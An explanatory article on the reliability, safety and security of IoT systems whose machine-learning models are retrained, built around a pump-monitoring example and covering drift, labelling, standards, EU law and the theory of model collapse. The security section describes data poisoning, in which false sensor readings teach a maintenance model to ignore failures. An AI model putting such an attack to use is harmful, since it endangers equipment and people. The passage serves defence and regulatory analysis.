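# Reliability, safety and security of IoT systems whose AI models are retrained

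## IoT systems, learned models and retraining

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical objects, such as thermostats, traffic lights and industrial pumps, that have sensors or motors and exchange data over a network. An IoT system is made up of these devices and the networks and services behind them. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2021) define an IoT device as an entity that interacts with the physical world "through sensing or actuating" in their joint standard 30147, on trustworthy IoT systems. The definition comes from an earlier edition of an IoT vocabulary, and the new edition (ISO/IEC, 2024) changed some definitions.

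In such a system, many sensors usually send their readings to a gateway, typically a small computer on the same site, which forwards them to a cloud service for storage and analysis. The cloud service may then send a command to an actuator, such as a valve or a motor switch, that changes something in the physical world. Toussaint and Ding (2020), in *Machine Learning Systems for Intelligent Services in the Internet of Things*, described this cloud-centred layout as the state of the art at the time.

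A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data rather than from rules written by an engineer. It can be anywhere from the devices to the cloud. *Challenges of and guidelines to standardization on artificial intelligence of things* (2023), a technical paper from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, describes a system in which the cloud prepares training data and stores models. Computers at the edge of the network, close to the devices, download those models and, if their hardware allows, train their own. The devices run a model on their own readings and receive updates to it.

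Suppose a water company runs 10,000 pumps, each with one vibration sensor. The whole fleet shares a single model, which uses a pump's recent readings to predict whether that pump will fail within the next 30 days. Once a month the company retrains the model, which means fitting it again, wholly or in part, on data gathered after release. The model between one retraining and the next is called a version, so ten years of monthly retraining produce 120 versions. This example is invented, although a public dataset of pump sensor readings exists. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) rejected that dataset for an experiment on retraining because accuracy on it was above 99.97% both before and after artificial changes were injected, so no retraining policy could outperform another.

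### One turn of the cycle

Each cycle starts with collecting readings, which takes several transfers even in a well-equipped system. *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (Scaramuzza and Tamburri, 2026) describes a remotely operated machine that buries power cables for offshore wind farms. Its controllers sent roughly 650 streams of measurements, at one reading a second, to a connector on the ship. The connector uploaded them to an onboard database, which synchronised with a copy in the office. Some records gave a depth and others an elevation, so the researchers had to convert them all to a fixed set of reference points.

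Next the company labels each reading with the answer the model should have given. For the pumps, the answer is whether a failure followed within 30 days. If a pump fails on 10 June, the company can label its 1 June reading that day; otherwise it must wait until 1 July. If the company trains on the labels it has on 1 July, breakdowns will be over-represented among the June readings.

The company can then train the model from scratch on old and new data together, or adjust the existing version with the new data. According to *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of training material on a European Commission code site, many organisations do both, with a full retraining every month or year and smaller updates in between when something is urgent. The smaller updates are faster but risk catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites parameters that earlier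 tasks depended on. A pump model that the company adjusted throughout a dry summer might do worse in winter than it did the year before.

A new version has to pass an acceptance test before it replaces the old one. The test data should come from a later period than the training data. Scaramuzza and Tamburri trained on the cables buried so far and tested on the next one, and they used only past cables even to compute the scaling constants. A random split of the pump data would put readings from the same pump in the same week in both the training and test sets, and the score would overstate the model's performance.

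The old version stays in service while the new one is being distributed. In Dasari's set-up, a retraining that starts at time t takes effect only at t + T_retrain + T_deploy, and no other retraining may start in between. If retrainings are scheduled every 500 steps but each takes 520 steps to complete, every second one is skipped because the previous one is still under way, and the system gets about half the planned retrainings. The pump company would have the same problem if it needed five weeks to put each monthly version into service.

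Monitoring is the last step of the cycle. A drift detector, a procedure that raises an alarm when incoming data or errors differ from a reference, can do part of the monitoring. An alarm may start the next retraining, or the company may respond by going back to the previous version if it kept a copy.

### Scheduled, alarm-triggered, online and federated retraining

Production teams often retrain on a fixed schedule or when a drift measure crosses a fixed threshold, according to *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026). Retraining on a schedule requires the least of a small device, which must send its readings and, if it runs the model on board, receive and store new versions. These updates can be small. Scaramuzza and Tamburri's cable-burying model fits in 32 kB, so sending a model of that size to 10,000 pumps would take 320 MB.

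Alarm-triggered retraining starts when a detector fires. One rule that Valli V and Ji tried waits until a drift score has stayed above 1.8 for three consecutive windows of data, so that a single odd batch does not trigger retraining. The device must either send enough data for a detector to run elsewhere or store reference statistics and compare new data with them itself. An alarm based on the model's errors also needs labels, as does the retraining that follows. In Valli V and Ji's system, an update does not run if its labels have not arrived.

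Online retraining adjusts the model after every reading or small batch. A device that does this itself needs memory for training as well as for prediction. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa et al., 2026) surveys about 70 works on learning in microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside most small devices, and treats working memory as the limit on what is feasible. That memory must have room for the step that condenses raw readings, the buffer of stored examples, the training procedure and the model, all at once. The most constrained devices in the survey have between 8 and 264 kB of working memory.

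The image model in *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026) needs about 235 KB of memory to make predictions and about 750 KB to train, because training must also store a gradient for every weight and the optimiser's running averages. The board it runs on has 8 MB of additional memory. *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2025) reports that typical boards have less than 512 KB of fast memory, and mentions a method for training small networks within 256 KB.

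In federated retraining, devices train on their own data and send their model updates to a server, which combines them into a shared model. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) describes the appeal as keeping raw data where they are. Each device needs enough memory to train, as well as the energy and connection to upload its result. The pump company would also be unable to inspect the readings, so a broken sensor that corrupts one device's update would be harder to find.

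Training on the device is still unusual in practice. Most of the works that Pavan and colleagues collected appeared after 2023, and sensor calibration was the only real application they found for data that keep changing. Monthly retraining in the cloud, as in the pump example, is fairly typical.

### Why operators retrain: three kinds of drift

Some models need retraining because they perform poorly from the first day, when their curated training data did not match conditions in the field. Others must handle a new user or task, or have one person's data removed after a legal request for erasure. The most common reason to retrain is drift, a change over time in the data a model receives or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Drift alone does not determine whether to retrain, because retraining costs money. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the decision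 as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of the mistakes an older model would make.

Write x for a pump's vibration readings and y for the correct answer, failure within 30 days or no failure. P(x) is then how often each reading occurs, P(y) how often pumps fail, and P(y | x) the probability of failure given a reading. The three are connected, because

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

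Let P₀ stand for the training period and P₁ for the present.

The distribution of inputs can change, so that P₁(x) ≠ P₀(x). In a hot summer, for example, the pumps run harder and high readings become more frequent, but any given reading carries the same risk as before. The model may still work well, but it will be less accurate if the new readings fall in a range where it had few training examples.

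The overall failure rate can change (**P₁(y) ≠ P₀(y)**) while failing pumps still vibrate as they did before. Suppose 1 pump in 100 used to fail within 30 days, and a poor batch of seals raises this to 2 in 100. If a vibration reading is ten times as common among failing pumps as among healthy ones, then by Bayes' rule it used to indicate a 9% risk of failure and now indicates 17%. A model that still outputs 9% underestimates the risk by almost half.

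**P₁(y | x) ≠ P₀(y | x).** Here the machine has changed because the company has fitted a new type of bearing, which fails at vibration levels the old type tolerated. The readings can look the same as before, although the risk of failure at each reading has risen. In that case, comparing new readings with old ones won't reveal the change, and the company will learn of it from breakdowns.

An ageing sensor is a mixed case because it can change both P(x) and P(y | x). Pavan and colleagues name age, temperature and mechanical stress as the causes of drift in physical sensors. Suppose a sensor loses a fifth of its sensitivity, so that a true vibration of 5 mm/s shows as 4. P(x) shifts downwards, and the pump appears calmer. P(y | x) also changes, because a reading of 4 now comes from a machine vibrating at 5. A model that raises the alarm at a reading of 5 will not do so until the true vibration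 reaches 6.25 mm/s.

Papers define "concept drift" differently. Dasari reserves the term for a change in P(y | x), which may be abrupt, gradual or recurring. Pavan and colleagues apply it to repeated changes anywhere in P(x, y), so two papers on concept drift may be about different problems. The difference matters in practice because a change in P(x) may not harm a model. In a set of 590,000 card transactions that Dasari examined, 190 of 428 input features had shifted clearly between the earlier and the later half, yet the model's performance fell inconsistently or not at all. This is only one dataset, and it concerns fraud rather than machinery.

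### Where the labels come from

People supply some of the data, and they make errors. For one cable in the offshore study, the crew's daily report gave a working period of nearly three hours, but the sensors showed that digging started many minutes after the reported start. Scaramuzza and Tamburri stopped relying on the reported times and instead used the longest stretch in which the machine's position along the cable kept increasing.

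Delayed outcomes are a second source, and the natural one for failure prediction, where the operator can wait to see whether the pump breaks. However, the model can alter these outcomes. If an alarm leads a crew to replace a bearing before the pump fails, the maintenance record may show a healthy pump after a vibration pattern that would have led to a breakdown. A version of the model fitted to that record will rate the pattern as harmless. Self-generated data are training data, like this record, whose inputs, labels or recorded outcomes an earlier version of the model produced or altered.

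A model's own predictions are the most direct kind of self-generated data, and developers use them as "pseudo-labels" when nothing better is available. Pavan and colleagues describe a system that learns a user's chosen wake word by labelling incoming audio with its own predictions. The next round of training then uses any wrong labels as if they were correct. Over many rounds, this can cause model collapse, a loss of accuracy or variety in successive versions of the model.

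Synthetic data generators are the remaining source of training data. A simulator could produce vibration traces for a type of failure that has occurred only twice in the fleet. One project in the survey by Pavan and colleagues fills a device's small buffer with artificial examples distilled from real ones. However, a generator fitted to the fleet's own history will have the same gaps as that history.

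Sometimes a second instrument on the device can supply the labels a model needs to adapt. Pavan and colleagues cite small drones on which the flight controller supplied labels for the camera model. Few systems have such an instrument, and the survey finds that a lack of labels often keeps laboratory methods out of real deployments.

### Conditions particular to IoT

Much of this also applies to a model that recommends films, but the process is harder to oversee in IoT systems. ISO/IEC lists the reasons in its 2021 standard, which includes reliability, safety and security among the characteristics that make up trustworthiness.

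Industrial IoT systems generally last more than ten years. If a pump sensor installed today gets a new model version every month, the people who produce the hundredth version may have had no part in the first and may have to rely on whatever notes their predecessors left.

Devices can also be very hard to monitor. Unmanaged devices may join the system, and users may not notice when something goes wrong. In a fleet of 10,000 sensors, some will be offline when a new version of the model goes out. If the model runs on the device, the company will then have several versions in use at once, and it may not know which pump has which version.

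Limited hardware makes a retrained model harder to check, because a device with a few hundred kilobytes of memory has little room for logs or for a second version to compare against the first. When the device itself does the learning, nobody can test the resulting model beforehand because, as Pavan and colleagues point out, it does not yet exist at the time of evaluation. Researchers instead test the learning procedure on recorded data.

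ISO/IEC allows that an IoT system assembled from other systems may have no one responsible for the whole. The standard then applies separately to each part that has an owner. ITU describes a market in which one vendor supplies the algorithms, another the cloud platform and a third the devices. It lists the lack of standard interfaces for delivering and updating algorithms as an open problem. The pump company might buy its sensors from one firm and its model from another, and leave repairs to a contractor. If the contractor switches to a cheaper bearing, P(y | x) changes that day, and no one has a duty to tell the firm that retrains the model.

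## How standards and laws define trustworthiness when a system changes

If the water company tells an insurer or a regulator that its pump monitoring is trustworthy, both sides need to know what the word means. Standards bodies divide it into trustworthiness attributes, which are properties a system must demonstrably have before anyone can call it trustworthy. In their 2021 standard, ISO/IEC name five for IoT systems: security, privacy, safety, reliability and resilience. The standard introduces the list with "including", so a company can add others, and the weight of each attribute depends on the system and its setting.

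ISO/IEC 30149 (2024), a later technical specification, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way" and has a clause for each of the same five characteristics. Verification needs objective evidence that the system meets its requirements "at a point of time". Evidence that the company gathers in March is therefore about the March version of the pump model, which the company will have replaced twice by May. Yet the specification defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim "has been or will be achieved". Test results can support a claim about the past, but a claim about next year is much harder to support because next year's versions do not exist yet.

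### Where the five attributes came from

*The Industrial Internet of Things Trustworthiness Framework Foundations* (Buchheit, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021), written by members of the Industrial Internet Consortium (IIC), an industry group, gives the history of the five characteristics used to define trustworthiness. In 1999, a Committee on Information Systems Trustworthiness drew up a similar list for networked information systems. The IIC began using the word "trustworthiness" for its five characteristics in early 2016, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reintroduced the term at about the same time with the same five.

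The IIC defines trustworthiness as the degree of confidence one has that the system performs as expected, despite environmental disturbances, human errors, system faults and attacks. This confidence is a property of the observer, whereas ISO/IEC defines trustworthiness as an "ability" of the system. After a bad retraining, the water company might remain confident for weeks in a model that no longer works. The IIC's four threats also leave out some routine changes. For example, a contractor might fit a new type of bearing on schedule, making the model's predictions wrong without any human error, system fault or attack.

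NIST's definition of trustworthiness is part of its framework for cyber-physical systems, its term for systems that join computing to physical processes. *Machine Learning Systems in the IoT* (Toussaint and Ding, 2020) reproduces the framework's nine "aspects", of which trustworthiness is one. Uncertainty comes under the functional aspect, adaptability under composition and maintainability under lifecycle. A retrained system depends on all three, but a designer who checked only the trustworthiness attributes would miss them. The table compares the definitions, taking NIST's from the summary in *Towards Trustworthy Edge Intelligence* (Toussaint Hutiri and Ding, 2022).

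| Attribute | ISO/IEC, 2021 | IIC (Buchheit and colleagues, 2021) | NIST (Toussaint Hutiri and Ding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | An item performs as required for a given interval under given conditions | A system or component performs its functions for a specified period under stated conditions | Stable, predictable performance in expected conditions |
| Resilience | Tolerance of malfunctions, or capacity to recover after stress | An acceptable level of service despite disruption | Withstanding the unexpected and returning to predictable, possibly degraded, performance |
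| Safety | No definition of its own; refers to ISO/IEC Guide 51 | No unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health | No catastrophic consequences for life, health, property, data or surroundings |
| Security | Protection against intentional subversion or forced failure | Protection from unintended or unauthorised access, change or destruction | Much the same as the IIC's, with damage and use added |
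| Privacy | No separate definition | People's right to control or influence what others collect, store and disclose about them | Keeping others from data in the system, to limit risks to personal information |

NIST has also approached trustworthiness by listing problems instead of attributes. In a draft white paper, Voas, Kuhn and colleagues (2018) listed 17 technical concerns that could hold back the adoption of IoT products, and judged that most had no solution at the time. They called the list necessarily incomplete because the industry was changing so fast. NIST was still developing the paper in January 2025.

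### Lists made for AI

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 describes a trustworthy AI system as valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. This list includes all five IoT attributes and adds others. The framework also uses the same definition of reliability, based on an item, an interval and conditions, so it does not solve the problem of an item that changes.

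Toussaint Hutiri and Ding compared the five IoT attributes (reliability, resilience, safety, security and privacy) with the seven requirements in the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI. Only two of the seven requirements overlap with any of the five attributes. "Technical robustness and safety" covers parts of reliability, resilience, safety and security, and "privacy and data governance" overlaps with privacy and security. Human oversight, transparency, fairness, societal well-being and accountability have no counterpart among the five, although Toussaint Hutiri and Ding connect them to other concerns in the NIST framework, such as monitorability and usability. They add that engineers can design to the NIST framework, while the ethics guidelines are aspirational and hard to turn into specifications.

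IoT and AI researchers sometimes use the same word for different things. In a study of devices that share energy, fairness meant making the most use of the available energy services over a period. In AI, fairness is about bias and whether a system works for everyone. Two teams asked to make an IoT system "fair" could therefore build different things.

A study of voice-activated services shows why fairness matters to reliability and security. A speaker-recognition system can let in a stranger, which harms security and privacy, or refuse its owner, which harms safety if the owner is calling for medical help. Developers usually tune such systems for average performance, which can hide high error rates for particular groups. For Indian women, the system accepted the wrong speaker at 13 times the average rate.

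The same thing could happen to the pumps when a new version replaces an old one. Suppose 9,000 pumps have old bearings and 1,000 have new ones, all with the same failure rate. The old version catches 80% of failures in both groups, while the new one catches 84% among the old bearings and 50% among the new. The new version looks slightly better because its average is 80.6%, even though it catches far fewer failures in the 1,000 pumps with new bearings.

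### Reliability: which item, under which conditions?

The 2021 ISO/IEC standard defines reliability as the ability of an "item" to perform as required, without failing, "for a given time interval, under given conditions". The interval may be measured in calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, as long as the company states the units. The conditions include the mode of operation, stress levels, the environment and maintenance. This definition works well for a bearing, because a manufacturer can test a few hundred identical ones and claim that 95% will run for 20,000 hours below 60 °C with yearly greasing.

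It is harder to write such a claim for the pump model. Failure needs a meaning first, so suppose the model fails in any month in which it misses more than a fifth of the pumps that break down. If the item is a single version, the interval cannot be longer than a month, and ten years of service would need 120 separate claims. The company could instead treat the whole monitoring service as the item, with retraining as one of its functions. A ten-year claim then makes sense, but it depends on every version:

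R(120 months) = r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₂₀

Here rₖ is the probability that version k runs for its month without failing, given that all earlier versions did. If every r is 0.99, the chance of ten years without a failed month is about 30%. For a 90% chance, every r would have to be about 0.9991. A month of service gives only one pass or fail per version, which is far too little evidence to establish that figure.

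The evidence also arrives late, because labels can take 30 days. The June version's record is complete only when the July version is about to be replaced. Any claim about the version in service must therefore rest on tests before release and on the record of earlier versions. Their record is relevant only if the company produced all the versions in the same way.

The company can plan for some drift in the conditions by stating a range, such as water temperatures between 2 and 25 °C. New bearings are harder to plan for. Maintenance is one of the conditions in the standard, so when the contractor changes supplier, the old reliability claim strictly speaking stops applying rather than becoming false, possibly without anyone at the company noticing.

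The model also changes the conditions it works under. When its alarms lead crews to replace bearings early, the pumps receive different maintenance from those in the original training data. The "given conditions" for version 20 therefore include maintenance that resulted partly from the predictions of versions 1 to 19.

Resilience suits a retrained system better. If the new bearings double the number of missed failures and a later version brings that number back down, the system has recovered from stress, which is all ISO/IEC's definition requires. The company can reasonably claim resilience for a service whose reliability it cannot demonstrate, but it should also say how long recovery takes. For the pumps, recovery would take at least two months, because labels take 30 days and putting a version into service takes another five weeks.

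### Safety when nobody can list the behaviour in advance

ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014), which gives standards writers guidance on safety, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Society's current values determine how much risk is tolerable. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The IIC credits its definition of safety to the Guide but words it more narrowly, counting damage to property or the environment only if it endangers someone's health. A burst water main that ruins an empty warehouse causes harm under the Guide's definition, but arguably not under the IIC's.

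To show that a system is safe, engineers carry out a hazard analysis. They list the ways the system could cause harm, estimate how likely and severe each is, add protections and judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Buchheit and colleagues describe the aim as finding the ranges of safe operation and designing the system to stay within them. Engineers must therefore know the limits of the system's behaviour before it goes into use.

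A company that retrains a model knows only some of the limits on how future versions will behave. It can be sure that every version will output a number between 0 and 1, but not how often that number will be wrong. Suppose 100 pumps fail each month, the model misses 10 of those failures, and one in 50 missed failures floods a basement. That makes an average of 0.2 floods a month, below the 0.3 that the company has decided is tolerable. If a new version misses 20 failures, the average rises to 0.4 and the system is no longer safe, even though the list of hazards has not changed.

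How much this matters depends on what the model controls. An earlier IIC paper, *AI Trustworthiness Challenges and Opportunities Related to IIoT* (Buchheit, Hickie and colleagues, 2019), sorts AI decisions into advisory, warning and autonomous ones. An advisory pump model supplies a list for the maintenance planner. A warning model requires an immediate decision from an operator who has no time to check whether the warning is right. An autonomous model stops the pump itself, so a false alarm can cut off a hospital's water. According to the paper, adaptation helps such systems respond to unforeseen situations but makes their decisions harder to predict and explain.

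ISO/IEC's 2024 specification offers a stricter way of stating a safety goal, borrowed from computer science. A safety property holds if a program never reaches a bad state in any possible execution. A model retrained each month is in effect a new program each time, so a proof about one version does not apply to the next. The property can still hold after retraining if something other than the model enforces it. For example, a mechanical valve that opens at 10 bar keeps the pressure below the bursting point whatever the model outputs. But the goal "no failing pump goes unnoticed" depends on the learned component, and no version will satisfy it in every case.

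### Security has to include the training data

In 2021, ISO/IEC defined security as protection against "intentional subversion or forced failure", achieved through confidentiality, integrity, availability, non-repudiation and accountability, with some aspects of usability. Engineers have usually applied these ideas to devices, networks and stored files. Retraining gives attackers another way to compromise the system, because anyone who can influence the readings used for retraining can influence the next version of the model. Deliberately corrupting training data or model updates is called poisoning.

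In 2019, Buchheit and colleagues described an attack that closely resembles the pump example. An attacker feeds false data to a predictive-maintenance system until it learns that low oil levels are acceptable, and the machines then damage themselves. Similarly, someone with physical access to a few sensors could make them report normal vibration on failing pumps, without breaking into the server that trains the model. The readings would come from authorised devices over encrypted connections, and the company's own staff would start the retraining, so the attack could succeed without any access control failing.

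ISO/IEC's definition of security covers deliberate tampering with training data because it is intentional subversion. The IIC's definition covers protection against "unintended or unauthorized" change, and it is open to interpretation whether this includes a model that tampered data changed during a routine, authorised retraining. An ageing sensor that under-reports vibration falls outside ISO/IEC's definition because no one intended the error, although the readings have lost integrity in the standard's sense of "accuracy and completeness". The IIC's word "unintended" can include it. The company has to check the readings for both problems, since the training data may look the same whether a sensor is old or someone has tampered with it.

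Toussaint and Ding trace these difficulties to classical machine learning's assumptions that the world is static, benign and closed. These assumptions rule out, respectively, new bearings, data poisoning and any kind of failure missing from the training data. Methods exist for relaxing each assumption, but they found it unclear when engineers can combine these methods and what new weaknesses the combination might create.

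### A conflict over the new bearings

The attributes can also conflict, as a single decision about the pumps can show. Voas and colleagues' draft came with a warning that requirements for performance, reliability, resilience and safety "may be at odds with" common security and privacy practices.

The contractor has fitted new bearings to 2,000 pumps, and 20 of these pumps now fail each month. The old model detects 80% of failures on old bearings but only 30% on new ones. Retraining it on the new data would restore the 80% rate, so each month of delay means about 10 more missed failures. The security team wants to hold all new readings for two months before anyone trains on them, so that crews can inspect a sample of pumps and confirm that the sensor readings are accurate. The hold would lead to about 20 more missed failures, but without it, a successful poisoning attack could hide failures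 across all 10,000 pumps.

Both teams understand their jobs, and the right choice depends on how likely an attack is and how much a missed failure costs. The company can probably estimate the cost well, but not the likelihood of an attack. It could also hold the readings from old bearings for two months and release those from the new ones after a quick inspection, which reduces the conflict but leaves the 2,000 pumps with weaker protection. Buchheit and colleagues recommend that designers record the reasons for such choices as part of the evidence that the system is trustworthy. If the system is retrained, designers need to revise this record regularly, because the balance between the two risks shifts once the new version is in place.

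### The AI Act after July 2026

Companies can choose their own definitions until a law imposes one. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether the pump model is high-risk depends on the definition of "safety component", which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this summer. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Functions that serve only performance, efficiency or convenience are not safety functions.

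A model that stops a pump before a main bursts would meet this definition. A model with the same parameters would probably not meet it if it only ranked repairs to save money.

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, mainly because the technical standards were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. As of October 2026, the Act's high-risk rules on changing systems have been enacted, but nobody has had to comply with them. The recitals of the Omnibus mention no change to Article 15(4) or Article 43(4), the provisions that deal most directly with systems that continue to learn.

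Systems already on the market before these dates have a grace period, which ends if the provider significantly changes the design. The European Union explains in a recital that further units of the same type and model also get the grace period as long as the design stays the same. It does not explain whether retraining counts as a design change. Retraining the same model on newer readings probably does not count, but adding a second sensor or switching to a different kind of model probably does. The grace period therefore gives suppliers some reason to keep an old design, even when a better one would catch more failures.

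For machinery, the Omnibus instead removed the direct application of most of the AI Act and told the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Those requirements include the whole section of the Act that contains Article 15, but not Article 43, which allows for planned changes. In the original machinery proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* (2021), the definition of a substantial modification already covered changes "by physical or digital means", so the manufacturer of a machine that learns cannot assume that software changes are exempt.

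### Freezing the model before approval

The simplest way to regulate a changing model is to prohibit the changes, and European aviation has mostly taken this approach. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) guidance on machine learning has covered models that developers train beforehand and freeze for approval, so a model that keeps learning in flight is outside its scope.

EASA's guidance is still developing. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists detailed specifications proposed in November 2025 and a third issue of its concept paper proposed in June 2026. The trade outlet Unmanned Airspace reports that the November proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning and generative AI to follow. The September paper neither permits nor forbids learning in operation, but it calls for configuration control,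 meaning a record of exactly which version is in use. It also suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment.

Developers can still retrain a frozen model by collecting data from the fleet, training a new version on the ground and submitting it with new evidence. Freezing rules out a model that changes without anyone examining the result, which would include any pump sensor that adjusts itself on site. It also causes delay, because an operator whose aircraft model drifts must wait for the next approved version or stop using the model. That delay seems reasonable where a missed failure can bring down an aircraft and the physical conditions change slowly, but it would be a serious drawback for a wearable device whose readings change with every new user.

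### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators in the United States oversee connected devices whose AI models are retrained. A connected heart monitor may need a new version every few months, and a full review each time would take longer than the version stays useful. In December 2022 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes a developer may make without a new approval. It is the best-developed example of approving changes in advance.

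In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for three documents that together form a plan for changing an AI-enabled device. The description of modifications sets out the planned changes specifically enough to verify. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test its performance and distribute the update. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change may affect another. A change that follows the plan needs no new submission, and the ordinary rules apply to any other change.

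For the pumps, such a plan might allow the company to refit the same model each month to readings from the same type of sensor. Each version would have to catch at least 80% of failures for every type of bearing, on data from after the training period, and raise no more than a fixed number of false alarms. The plan would not cover a new type of sensor, or using the model to stop pumps when the original approval covered only advice. The plan solves part of the reliability problem because the review covers the procedure that produces the versions. But it depends heavily on the test. If the labels in the test data come from pumps that crews repaired because of earlier alarms, a version could pass every month while getting steadily worse.

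Article 43(4) of the AI Act similarly requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, whenever someone modifies it substantially. For a system that continues to learn after it reaches the market, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

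This only partly resembles the American plan, because the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan itself. Under the AI Act, the provider of a safety component for water supply carries out its own conformity assessment without an outside body, so it would both write and approve the change plan. A regulator might first see the plan after an accident. The Act also leaves open whether a model "continues to learn" if engineers retrain it monthly in the cloud and the version in service never changes by itself. This ambiguity may matter less than it seems, because the Act's general definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment.

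### Treating a change as a new product

Under the AI Act, an unplanned change is a "substantial modification" if it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. This depends on the effects of the change, regardless of its size. A complete retraining that leaves accuracy and robustness intact may not qualify, whereas a small adjustment to the alarm threshold may qualify if it pushes missed failures above the declared level. The company therefore has to test a new version before it can know whether the law requires an assessment of it.

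The Act also makes anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system take on the duties of its provider. If the water company buys a model from a supplier and retrains it on data from its own pumps in a way the supplier did not plan for, the company may become the provider and be responsible for documentation and monitoring. It would need the supplier's records to carry out these duties properly, and the contract may not entitle it to them.

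The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies the same idea to the security of connected products. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. A change to a product already on the market is a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the Act's essential cybersecurity requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. Most new versions of a vibration model would do neither, but a new version of a model that detects intruders on the sensor network easily could, since the product's security depends on it. Unlike the AI Act's definition, the definition here has no exception for planned changes, although a recital takes into account whether the manufacturer foresaw a change of purpose.

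The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act overlap in Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to guard, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate training data (data poisoning). The European Union confirmed in the Omnibus that a high-risk system that fulfils the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers that part. A declaration that covers encryption and software updates but not training data would therefore not satisfy the requirement on data poisoning.

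### Feedback loops in Article 15(4)

Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as possible means. It also covers feedback loops, in which a model's output affects the data on which it is later trained. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market must develop them so as to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence the input for future operations. They must also address any remaining loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

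The provision sets no threshold or test, so a provider has to decide what "as far as possible" means and defend the decision. It also fits some loops better than others, and it fits the wake-word detector that trains on its own predictions easily.

The pumps are a harder case because the repair records that distort the next version's training can follow correct alarms. A strict reading of "possibly biased outputs" might not cover this loop, even though the loop can lead to missed failures. A broader reading, which covers any distortion the model introduces into its own training data, fits the article's purpose better. Under that reading, the water company would have to record every repair that followed an alarm and the condition of the bearing the crew removed.

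## Theory of models trained on their own output

Recording the condition of every bearing a crew removes takes time, though Article 15(4) of the AI Act arguably requires it. Whether it is worth the time depends on how a model affects its own later training data, which it can do in three ways. The model may generate the inputs, as a simulator fitted to old vibration traces does when it produces new ones. It may supply the labels, as the wake-word detector does. Or people and machines may act on its output, which changes later sensor data and repair records.

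For an IoT classifier, the problems mostly come from training on its own labels or on data that its actions have affected. The pump model doesn't generate vibration readings, but its alarms send out crews, and the company may be tempted to let it label readings whose outcomes are still unknown. A controller that sets a pump's speed always affects its own training data, because every reading it later trains on comes from a pump running at a speed the controller set. Generated inputs matter where real examples are scarce or a device has too little memory to store them.

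### Fitting a bell curve to its own samples

The theory of generated inputs is easiest to follow with a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, which has only a mean μ and a variance σ². Suppose the company fits one to n vibration readings from healthy pumps, draws n artificial readings from the fitted curve, discards the real ones and fits the next version to the artificial ones. It fits by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. The estimated mean is then the average reading x̄, and the estimated variance is

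v = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

On average this estimate is slightly too small, because x̄ comes from the same readings and lies closer to them than μ does. The size of the error follows from an identity:

Σ (xᵢ − μ)² = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)².

The left side has an expected value of nσ² and the last term has an expected value of σ². The middle term must therefore average (n − 1)σ², so v averages (1 − 1/n)σ². The next version starts from v instead of σ² and loses the same fraction again. After t generations the expected variance is

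(1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ².

With 100 readings per generation, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations, and 30% after 120 generations, or ten years of monthly retraining. The artificial pumps become more and more alike, so a detector trained on them would treat a healthy pump that runs a little roughly as abnormal.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at σ² in every generation. The variance in almost every run still goes to zero, while in a few runs it grows large enough to keep the average at σ². Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a long product of such factors tends to shrink. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99%. The logarithm of the variance falls by about 1/n per generation on average, and nothing corrects the decline because each version is fitted only to samples from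 the one before.

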